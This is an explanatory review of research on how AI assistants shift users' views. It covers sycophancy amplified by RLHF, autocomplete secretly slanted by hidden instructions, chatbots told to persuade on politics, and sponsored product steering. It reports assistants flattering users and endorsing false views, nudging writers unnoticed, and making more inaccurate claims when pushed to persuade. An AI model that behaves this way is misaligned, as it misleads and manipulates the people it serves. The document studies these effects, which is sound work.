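# How conversations with AI assistants change people's opinions and preferences

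## What counts as a shift, and how it is measured

An AI assistant is a system that people converse or write with, built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing). ChatGPT and Claude are assistants in this sense, and so is an autocomplete tool that suggests the rest of a sentence. People who use one sometimes change their opinion, become surer of the opinion they already had, or become more eager to keep talking to the assistant. Researchers in several fields have run experiments to measure these shifts, and most of the experiments use the same few methods and terms.

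In December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Three years earlier, the company had reported 100 million, according to a Chinese technology report, IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). These are the company's own figures for a single product, and they don't show how many users ever discuss politics or their private lives with it.

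An assistant can influence its user in at least four ways. It can argue for a position with reasons and evidence, usually because somebody instructed it to. It can suggest wording, and a writing tool that suggests how to end a sentence also suggests, to some extent, what the sentence should claim. It can agree with the user, who then leaves more confident in a view that nobody tested. And it can form a bond by presenting itself as a friend the user wants to go back to. These ways overlap, since an assistant that agrees with someone will often also give them arguments for the shared view.

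### Why assistants tend to agree

AI assistants generally argue for a cause only when instructed to, but they often agree with users without being told to, probably because of how developers train them. An assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than is warranted is usually called sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define it more narrowly, in a form they can express mathematically, as how often an assistant endorses the user's view when that view is false. Under either definition, it is not sycophantic to tell a user he is right when he is.

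After a language model has learned from text, its developer puts it through post-training, which shapes how it answers. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks and can then score any reply. The developer then trains the assistant to give higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. If the raters even slightly favour replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns this preference, and the final step can amplify it.

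In the idealised case that Shapira and his co-authors analyse, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e*^(β × score), where β stands for how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. In an invented example, a user's message contains a mistake, and before this training the assistant goes along with it 30% of the time. The reward model gives agreeing replies one point more than correcting ones. After training with β at 1, the assistant agrees 54% of the time. With β at 2, it agrees 76% of the time, even though the raters' preference is the same.

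The same formula implies that training reduces sycophancy if the reward model scores corrections higher, and that there is very little to amplify if the assistant almost never accepted the mistake to begin with. The argument therefore depends on what raters prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of human preference data, in which replies that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models commonly favoured agreement on some share of the messages, and that the assistant's behaviour shifted accordingly. These findings make training a good explanation for sycophancy, but they do not establish how much of any particular product's flattery it causes.

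### Attitudes, beliefs, confidence and preferences

"Changing someone's mind" can mean changing their attitude, a factual belief, or their confidence. An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something, such as a tax on sugary drinks. A factual belief, such as the belief that the tax reduced sales somewhere, can be true or false. Confidence is how sure the person is of either, and it can rise while the attitude stays the same. For this reason, an experiment on flattering chatbots by Rathje and colleagues, described in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), measured how extreme people's political views were and how certain they felt separately.

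A preference is what a person wants or would choose, including whether they want more contact with the assistant. Researchers can measure preferences by asking people or by watching them choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants picked a book with the help of a shopping assistant. When the assistant only placed sponsored books first, 26.8% of participants chose one. When it actively promoted them, 55.5% did, even with a "Sponsored" label and a prior briefing that some products would be promoted. The experimenters then offered cash in place of the book. Participants in the persuasion conditions valued their choices at least as highly as those the assistant had not tried to persuade, which suggests that they had not simply yielded out of politeness.

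Studies also need to measure opinions and actions separately. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both whether participants signed a real petition and how their attitudes changed. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) sort the outcomes studied into attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and warn that some studies substitute people's ratings of how persuasive a message is. Those ratings may overstate how much the message would influence anyone.

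The view a person expresses may also differ from the one they would hold on reflection. A rating given a minute after a conversation is an expressed view, and it may not last after a night's sleep or a talk with a friend who disagrees. Asking again later is a partial check on this, as was the cash offer. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares shifts after AI conversations with those in deliberative polls, where people study and discuss an issue before answering.

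A large shift can be an improvement, as when good evidence persuades someone to give up a false belief about a vaccine. Someone who moves only two points on the scale because of an invented statistic is worse off. Judging whether a shift is harmful therefore requires knowing what moved the person and whether the claims were true, as well as how large the shift was.

### Rate, converse, rate again

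Most of the experiments follow one design. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used it on the largest scale, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated a randomly assigned political issue on a three-question scale from 0 to 100. Most then had a conversation of two to ten turns with an assistant instructed to argue for one side, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Both groups then answered the same three questions again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for participants' initial ratings.

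Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) followed the same procedure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They asked participants three plain questions: whether they opposed or supported the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. They then reversed the score on the second answer and averaged the three.

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the outset, apart from chance differences. The control group then shows what would have happened anyway, since people shift a little just from answering the same question twice. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on spoken conversations, the 164 control participants talked to no assistant, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a conversation's content from the effect of having one. An active control group makes this possible because its members also chat with an assistant,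 but about an unrelated topic. *DeliberationBench* had its control group chat about travel, a sensible precaution because half of its twelve topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, and any conversation with a chatbot might teach participants something about those.

Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six known experiments on 13,163 American adults to compare rating people once with rating them twice. Researchers had long feared that a first rating might prime participants to think about the issue, make them stick to their first answer for consistency, or give away the purpose of the study. Rating people twice made the estimated effects slightly smaller but much more precise, because people differ from one another far more than a conversation moves them, and the first rating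 removes most of that variation. According to an earlier calculation cited in the paper, reliably detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations takes about 1,000 participants if they are rated once, and 200 to 600 if they are rated twice.

An active control still leaves two problems. The first is that some participants pay little attention. If they are equally common in both groups, they mostly add noise and pull the measured effect towards zero, so researchers try to screen them out before assignment. The second, more serious problem is that participants may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Someone who has just heard ten minutes of argument for a policy can guess which answer that is, but someone in the control group who has chatted about travel cannot.

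Economists and political scientists call this a demand effect. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson's review of the evidence, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), concludes that its potential impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it. In one of the larger tests, *Demand effects in survey experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five standard designs with more than 12,000 participants, and they also think online surveys resist the effect well. A researcher named Sood, cited in the statistics blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), offers a less comforting explanation, which is that participants may fail to please the experimenter only because they are not paying attention.

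That reading fits conversation experiments less well, since participants have to write replies. The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr offers some indirect evidence. All 1,500 participants talked to the same persuasive chatbot, but one group first saw a card with the chatbot's instructions and the position it would argue for. If people had been trying to oblige, telling them the desired answer should have increased the shift. Instead, the shift was about half as large, at 6.3 points rather than 12.6. Participants were also evidently paying attention, since 97.8% of a second group, which saw only a notice that the chatbot was an AI, remembered the notice. But the card revealed a campaign's aim, which is not quite the same as a researcher's hypothesis, so the result weakens the objection but does not rule it out.

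The 12.6 points are a before-and-after change on issues chosen because people had proved persuadable on them. Every group in that experiment had a persuasive conversation, so the figure is not comparable with an effect measured against a control group.

### Reading an effect

In an invented example, a treated group rates a policy on a 0–100 scale, averaging 50 before the conversation and 58 after it. The control group goes from 50 to 51. The treated group rose by 8 points but would have risen by 1 anyway, so the effect is 7 percentage points (pp), where one percentage point is one unit on the scale.

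Studies that use other scales report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's ratings spread around the average. With a standard deviation of 25 (the real figure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's sample was 25.7), the effect in the example is 7 ÷ 25 = 0.28. Conversion is hard to avoid when, as Hölbling and colleagues found, one study uses a five-point scale, another a 101-point scale and a third a yes-or-no question. But it can mislead, because on an issue where most people already agree, the standard deviation might be 15, and the same 7 pp would count as 0.47.

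An average also doesn't show how many people changed sides. Suppose half of a group starts at 30, against the policy, and half at 70, in favour, so the average is 50. If everybody moves up by 8, the average rises to 58 but nobody crosses the midpoint. The average also rises to 58 if a fifth of the group moves from 30 to 70 and the rest stay where they were, or if the supporters rise to 96 and the opponents fall to 20, which leaves the two camps much further apart.

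There are hints of such mixtures in real data. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), an exploratory study of 336 participants' conversations, suggests that moderates were easier to persuade, while some people with extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. Hackenburg and colleagues provide much stronger evidence, reporting an average effect of 9.4 percentage points across all participants and 15.2 among those who disagreed at the start. Part of that gap may exist because people who already agree can't move as far. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points.

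To measure how long an effect lasts, researchers calculate retention, the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later date. If the groups in the invented example return a month later and differ by 2.8 pp, retention is 2.8 ÷ 7, or 40%. The control group has to return too, because news and second thoughts change opinions in both groups. Hackenburg and his co-authors found retention of 36% and 42% after a month in two sets of conversations with one of their models. High retention doesn't always mean a large remaining effect. For example, 80% of a 5 pp effect is 4 pp, while 40% of a 15 pp effect is 6 pp.

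Some participants also drop out before the follow-up. If they are the ones the conversation annoyed, the effect will look more durable than it was. Researchers can compare return rates between groups and recalculate the result under pessimistic assumptions about the missing participants, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) does for its comparison of AI and human persuaders.

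## Writing assistants that suggest opinions

Autocomplete can influence a writer's opinion without anyone openly arguing for a view. The tool suggests the next few words, which the writer can accept, change or ignore. Earlier work had suggested that biased suggestions could influence reviews of films and restaurants, but their effect on opinions about public issues was still unknown. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether a tool that favours one side of a question changes what people write and what they think. They called this influence latent persuasion, because the tool makes sentences on one side easier to write and users may never notice the slant.

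### The 2023 experiment on social media

The researchers built a copy of a Reddit discussion page and asked 1,506 American adults to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they paused. They could accept the suggestion word by word with the tab key, ask for another or ignore it.

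The researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society or, for the other assisted group, why it is bad. With this instruction alone, the suggestions shifted toward the writer's view when the writer argued strongly for the opposite side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both in place, raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

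A separate group of 500 judges then labelled the participants' sentences. People who wrote unaided argued that social media is bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Compared with them, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average essay by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

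To some extent, paid participants accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. Essays written in less than 160 seconds shifted most, by 0.38, but those that took four to six minutes still shifted by 0.20. On average, participants typed 63% of their sentences entirely themselves.

The essays alone can't show whether anybody's opinion changed, so Jakesch and his co-authors surveyed participants after the task. They avoided asking the main question right after the essay, to make its purpose less obvious. Of the people who had written unaided, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant, an effect of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant produced an effect of 0.19 in the other direction. Measured this way, opinions moved less than half as far as the essays, as one would expect if some participants wrote things they didn't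 fully believe.

The control group had no assistant, but the use of an AI tool can't by itself explain the shifts, because the two assisted groups used the same tool and moved in opposite directions. The lack of opinion ratings from before the task is a harder problem. The researchers didn't want to commit people to an answer, so they asked only afterwards what people had believed before the task. Even these recollections differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant people had used, so they are a poor record of people's original opinions.

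Few participants noticed the slant. When the assistant supported a participant's own view, only 10% found its suggestions unbalanced. When it contradicted their view, 30% did, but more than half still agreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Only about a fifth of this second group thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, and only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. Both findings are some evidence against the idea that participants were trying to please the researchers.

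### The experiments published in 2026

Most of the same team later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in total. Both were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published the experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

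Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered questions about testing, mixed with questions on unrelated topics to disguise the aim.

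The people with the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group. The scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Half a point is an eighth of that range, so the reported shift is a little under 12.5 points out of 100. This is in the same range as the 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured for assistants that argue openly, but the comparison is rough because people could answer only in whole steps.

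The second experiment addressed the main weakness of the 2023 study by recording people's opinions weeks before they wrote. The 1,097 participants each wrote about one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, which leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Someone who began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view" might see a continuation claiming that the punishment violates the Eighth Amendment of the US constitution, which bans cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of participants who received suggestions again moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group's opinions did not change. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

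The new topics matter because Jakesch and his colleagues had deliberately picked one on which few people hold entrenched views. Many Americans already have an opinion on the death penalty, so a shift there is harder to explain as people making up their minds for the first time. However, press accounts give only an average shift of almost half a point across the four topics, so opinions on one of them could have changed very little.

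### Do people come to believe what they have written?

The researchers' explanation draws on an old finding in psychology, often called self-persuasion, that people who write in favour of a position tend to move towards it. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the exact process, but she named three possibilities.

Suppose a woman with mild doubts about fracking accepts a suggested sentence about the jobs it creates and adds two more of her own. She may feel uncomfortable that her essay contradicts her opinion, and adjust the opinion to match (cognitive dissonance). If she had no settled opinion, she may infer one from what she has written (self-perception). Or the arguments about jobs may come to mind first when she answers the survey, because she has just been working with them (biased scanning).

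The group that read the arguments as a list is the most direct test of whether writing matters. Their opinions shifted less than those of the people with autocomplete. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* takes this as evidence that the influence comes partly from getting people to work the biased views into their own text. That is plausible, but the list differed from the suggestions in other ways. Participants read the list once, before they began writing, and could skim it. The suggestions appeared repeatedly, mid-sentence, and continued whatever the person had just typed. Some of the extra effect may come from this timing and repetition, and that part would occur even if nobody used the suggestions in their text.

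About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words, yet their opinions shifted too. The simplest self-persuasion account does not easily explain this, because these people had not written the AI's sentences. They are also unlikely to have simply agreed with the AI from the start. In the 2023 experiment, participants who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so a group that accepted none should contain more opponents than average and look less favourable to the AI's side if the suggestions had no effect.

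However, a person can refuse a suggestion and still write about its subject. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analyzed the logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and sorted the suggestions and essays into twenty topics, such as mental health. Seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. Some of this correlation probably arises because what people write also influences the suggestions they see. A language model continues the text it is given, so someone who starts writing about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness.

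Bhat and his co-authors interviewed 19 people who had written about social media with an assistant whose suggestions favored one side. The participants watched a replay of their own session, pausing to recall what they had been thinking. Several said they had stopped to compose a thought and found a finished sentence on the screen. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing", one of them recalled. "I'm reading the sentence." Checking whether they agreed took less effort than thinking of something themselves, and they often accepted a sentence because it didn't contradict their views. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions, reasoning that they weren't wrong. Another noticed that he had drifted from his neutral starting point but was content with the result, since he could have changed the text back.

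Of the three explanations, biased scanning fits these observations best. It requires only that the suggestions determine which considerations a person has in mind, which can happen whether or not the person accepts them. Dissonance and self-perception both require an essay that leans towards the AI's side. They could still explain the results for people who accepted no suggestions if those people's own sentences leaned that way. Having judges rate those essays separately would show whether they did.

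Jakesch and his colleagues doubted that new arguments explained much of the effect, because the essays were slanted from the first sentence and did not become more slanted later. This is weak evidence, because the first suggestion could arrive before the writer had finished a sentence, and one good argument at that point might influence all five sentences. They also noted that people who accepted many suggestions were strongly influenced, and took this as support for the idea that behaviour affects opinion. But people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its text, so this pattern could appear even if accepting text changed nobody's mind.

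### Whether warnings help

In the second of the 2026 experiments, the researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Naaman, the senior researcher, said that "nothing helped", according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci had expected the warning to work, partly because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

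The experiment spread 1,097 people over several groups, so it could have missed a modest reduction. The wording of the message may also matter, and press accounts describe it differently. Dolan writes that participants learned of the tool's bias, while Science News compares the message to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

Other experiments suggest that the content of a warning matters a lot. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested messages about four policies, including geoengineering and pay for college athletes. Participants were told that an AI had written the message, that a human had, or nothing about who wrote it. The AI label did not make the messages less persuasive. Readers can't tell from such a label which way to correct.

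*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested a more pointed message, that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party the reader opposed. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans held a short conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to talk them out of an economic misconception. Some of them read the message beforehand, and one version added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. The perceived bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the card revealing the chatbot's instructions also shifted their views less.

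In both of those cases, people knew from the warning which side the AI was on, and they could resist its open attempt to persuade them. When a suggestion appears while someone is writing a sentence, it looks like help with their own essay rather than an attempt to persuade them. If they agree with it, knowing that the tool is biased gives them no particular reason to refuse it.

People also need a way to check the AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples as healthy or diseased by the proportion of dark or light cells, with recommendations from an AI that was sometimes wrong. A warning did reduce the bias they picked up from the AI. But they could check its recommendations by looking at the samples, and there is no equivalent check on whether felons should vote. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that warnings might need to appear alongside the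 biased suggestions, while people are writing. Her team has not yet tested this.

### Durability and replication

None of these experiments measured how long the shift lasts. Jakesch and his colleagues left that question to future studies, though they called the change in opinion "likely transient" when discussing the ethics of their experiment. The 2026 experiments measured only short-term effects, although the second recorded opinions weeks in advance. It is therefore unknown whether someone whose opinion on the death penalty moved half a point still held the new opinion a week later, or whether using a slanted tool every day would increase the shift.

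The experiments measured answers to a survey taken after an essay, not votes, which limits what the figures imply for politics. Naaman told Science News that moving 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election, and the concern is reasonable when so many people use the same few models. But a shift that disappears within days would affect the votes only of people who wrote about the issue just before voting.

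The 2026 experiments count as a replication of the 2023 study, with newer models, more topics and, in the second experiment, a better design. But Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on the 2023 study, the 2026 experiments and the reanalysis of the logs. There still seems to be no independent replication and no published failure to replicate.

### Bias in the tools people actually use

In all of these experiments the researchers built in the bias themselves, partly to see what was possible. Jakesch and his colleagues expected most commercial products to be less consistent in their opinions. When they gave GPT-3 only one hidden instruction, its suggestions tended to match the views of a writer who argued firmly for the other side. An ordinary autocomplete tool has no such instruction, so it may be more likely to reinforce what a person is already saying than to change their mind.

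The best evidence on unmodified assistants points in a similar direction. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political propositions drawn from a list of 100. One of three assistants (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o, all current in mid-2025) then produced its own version from the writer's rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed it only 23% of the time, usually very little, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

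About 10,000 readers, who did not know that AI was involved, then rated the paragraphs. The same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their politics on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, with AI help than without it. All three assistants distorted readers' impressions to a similar degree. The distortions were smaller when the assistant only improved or rewrote a full paragraph that the writer had provided.

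These assistants exaggerated the opinion a writer already had, whereas the tools in the earlier experiments pushed all writers toward the same side. Röttger and his co-authors measured how readers saw the writers, but did not test whether the writers' own attitudes changed. If people come to believe what they have written, approving a slightly exaggerated paragraph could make a writer slightly more extreme, but nobody has shown this. Composing their own paragraph before seeing the AI's may also have given the writers some protection. Naaman takes the same precaution in his own work, using AI only after he has written down his thoughts.

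In a further experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points further than human ones. The difference was 2.9 points for the paragraphs the AI had distorted most, and was not significant for those it had distorted least.

Röttger and colleagues also found that warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. A new group of writers had to acknowledge a notice, which for some of them stated that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Instructing the assistant to preserve the writer's stance didn't clearly help either. The exaggeration fell from 7.4 points to 3.4 when the assistant produced several drafts and the researchers automatically selected the one whose predicted stance was closest to the writer's own. But writers preferred these versions to their own paragraphs in only 48.8% of cases,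 down from 58.9%. Most had said that they did not want to seem more extreme, but the less exaggerated drafts also made them seem less confident and less clear.

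## Chatbots instructed to persuade on political issues

Researchers have much more data on chatbots that argue openly for one side than on slanted writing tools, which can shift opinions without arguing for anything. Most of the data on these chatbots comes from two studies published on the same day in December 2025. In *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues used experiments in Britain to work out which features make a chatbot persuasive. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots campaign for real candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Hause Lin and David Rand worked on both studies, so where the results agree, they are not fully independent.

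### Three experiments in Britain

The British experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 on Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total but only 42,357 different people, because many took part in more than one. Before the conversation, participants explained their first rating in writing. They could stop after two turns without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

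The first set of conversations covered ten positions, which the researchers chose partly because public support for them was middling and so could move either way. The rest drew on 697 positions in areas such as housing, immigration and defence. This breadth is a strength, since an experiment on one or two topics may happen to pick ones where opinions are unusually easy to change.

The 19 language models ranged from a very small one in Alibaba's Qwen family to GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. The average effect was 9.4 points, but the smallest Qwen model moved opinions by 1.2 points, barely distinguishable from zero, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8.

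### What made a chatbot more persuasive

The table gives the main estimates by Hackenburg and colleagues of how much each feature added to the effect, in percentage points.

| Feature | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training, all models | 1.6 |
| Ten times the computing power, open models with identical post-training | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
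| Reward model selects the replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model selects the replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |

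Persuasiveness increased less with model size than some had feared. A steep increase would have favoured whoever owned the largest models. Larger models did persuade more when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among commercial models, which each developer trains in its own way, the relationship nearly disappeared. Ten times the computing power was associated with an estimated gain of 0.3 points, with a plausible range of −1.2 to 1.9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are thought to be considerably larger, though developers keep the sizes secret and the comparison relies on outside estimates. Even if the overall trend continued, a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the largest ones then available would add only about 3.2 points to a baseline of 10.6.

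Comparing the two versions of GPT-4o is more informative, because they are thought to be the same size and to differ only in OpenAI's post-training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, so they could not tell which part of the training made the difference or whether anyone intended it. Even so, a routine update can change how persuasive an assistant is by more than a large increase in size would.

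The researchers also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. Training open models on earlier conversations that had gone well made no clear difference. It worked better to generate several possible replies and choose among them with a reward model, which predicted how far each reply would shift the user's opinion. In an earlier version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that this method raised the effect of a small Llama model from Meta from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, write that training for persuasion made models up to 50% more effective, but that figure describes a best case like the small Llama model. Commercial models gained 0.6 points on average, and in one of the two experiments that tested them they gained nothing. The small model's gain matters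 mainly because anyone can obtain such models and use them without the safeguards that large companies build into their own products.

People have worried about political arguments tailored to the individual since the British firm Cambridge Analytica claimed to have used them during the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election. The researchers tried three ways of giving the chatbot information about the user. All three included the user's opinion and reasons, and two also included age, gender, education and party. None added more than a point to the persuasive effect. This suggests that the same arguments work about equally well on most people, because tailoring would help more if different people needed different arguments. However, chatbots without this information could still adapt to whatever the user wrote, which may have given them some of the benefit of tailoring.

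A single 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers' opinions by 6.1 points, and one by GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9. Both shifts were about two-thirds as large as those from a whole conversation.

### Persuasion and the number of claims

In each conversation, the chatbot followed one of eight instructions, most of them based on research into how people persuade each other. The instruction to supply facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Two well-regarded techniques did worse than the bare instruction: deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, and moral reframing, which ties the argument to the listener's own values. Both may still work for human canvassers, since people may find an AI less empathetic.

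To find out why facts worked, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in every conversation, a measure they call information density. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts closely matched the model's (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect). Instructions that led to more claims also led to larger shifts in opinion, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to give facts, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

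This is strong evidence that information matters, but it does not establish that making more claims causes more persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots' instructions, not the number of claims they made, and a chatbot told to give evidence may also sound more expert or keep closer to the subject. The correlation between claims and persuasion was also imprecise because there were only eight instructions. The estimate was 0.77, but values from 0.09 to 0.99 were plausible.

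The number of claims also doesn't explain every result. With the reward model, the open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about a third of a point, but the effect rose by 2.3 points. Most of that increase presumably came from something else, such as which claims the chatbot made or how well they addressed the user's last message.

Lin and colleagues ran a more direct test in Canada and Poland, telling some chatbots to campaign without using facts and evidence. Normally, people who had talked to chatbots on opposite sides ended up about 10 points apart in both countries. With the no-facts instruction, the gap fell to 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. This test also changes more than one thing, because a chatbot that has to avoid facts loses much of what it could say about a candidate. But the results are consistent with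 the British ones, despite the different method and countries.

Both results contradict a common view in political psychology that people mostly reject facts that conflict with their loyalties and that a persuader should appeal to identity or emotion instead. They fit better with earlier experiments on human campaigns, in which voters' opinions shifted most when they learned something about a candidate they knew little about.

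### More persuasion, less accuracy

If chatbots persuade by supplying information, it matters whether the information is true. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by chatbots on a scale from 0 to 100. It scored 81% of them above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Professional fact-checkers also rated a sample, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84. All the sampled messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the correlation is weaker evidence of how well the method judged claims by other models.

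The conditions that made chatbots most persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to give facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the same instruction lowered the share from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also 12.5 points less accurate overall than the older one. Using the reward model lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points.

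Persuasiveness and accuracy do not always conflict. Among open models with the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on earlier persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make the models more persuasive. The trade-off seems to come from particular ways of making a chatbot persuasive, so developers might be able to avoid some of it.

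False claims might themselves persuade people, or they might just accompany a large number of claims. Rand favours the second explanation. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," he said, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In one condition, the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Their other analysis, which covered all the conditions, is more convincing. It found that the number of inaccurate claims did not predict larger shifts after accounting for the total number of claims. A chatbot that has to produce 25 claims on a narrow subject may run out of well-supported ones and continue with worse ones.

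The researchers also estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be with the best combination of features. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, then measured their actual effect. These conversations shifted opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A user would hear about seven inaccurate claims instead of one. This happened without anyone instructing the chatbots to lie, which makes it harder to prevent with a rule against deliberate disinformation.

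### One month later

Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the first experiment for their attitudes again after a month. The retention estimates cover people who had talked to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and answered both times, compared with a control group. The effect fell from 8.8 points to 3.2 (36% retained) on the ten selected issues, and from 9.0 to 3.8 (42% retained) in the conversations on the broader set of issues. Rand gave a higher figure for Britain, around half, in an AFP report carried by The Star's *Studies* (2025), but the study's tables do not support that figure for conversations.

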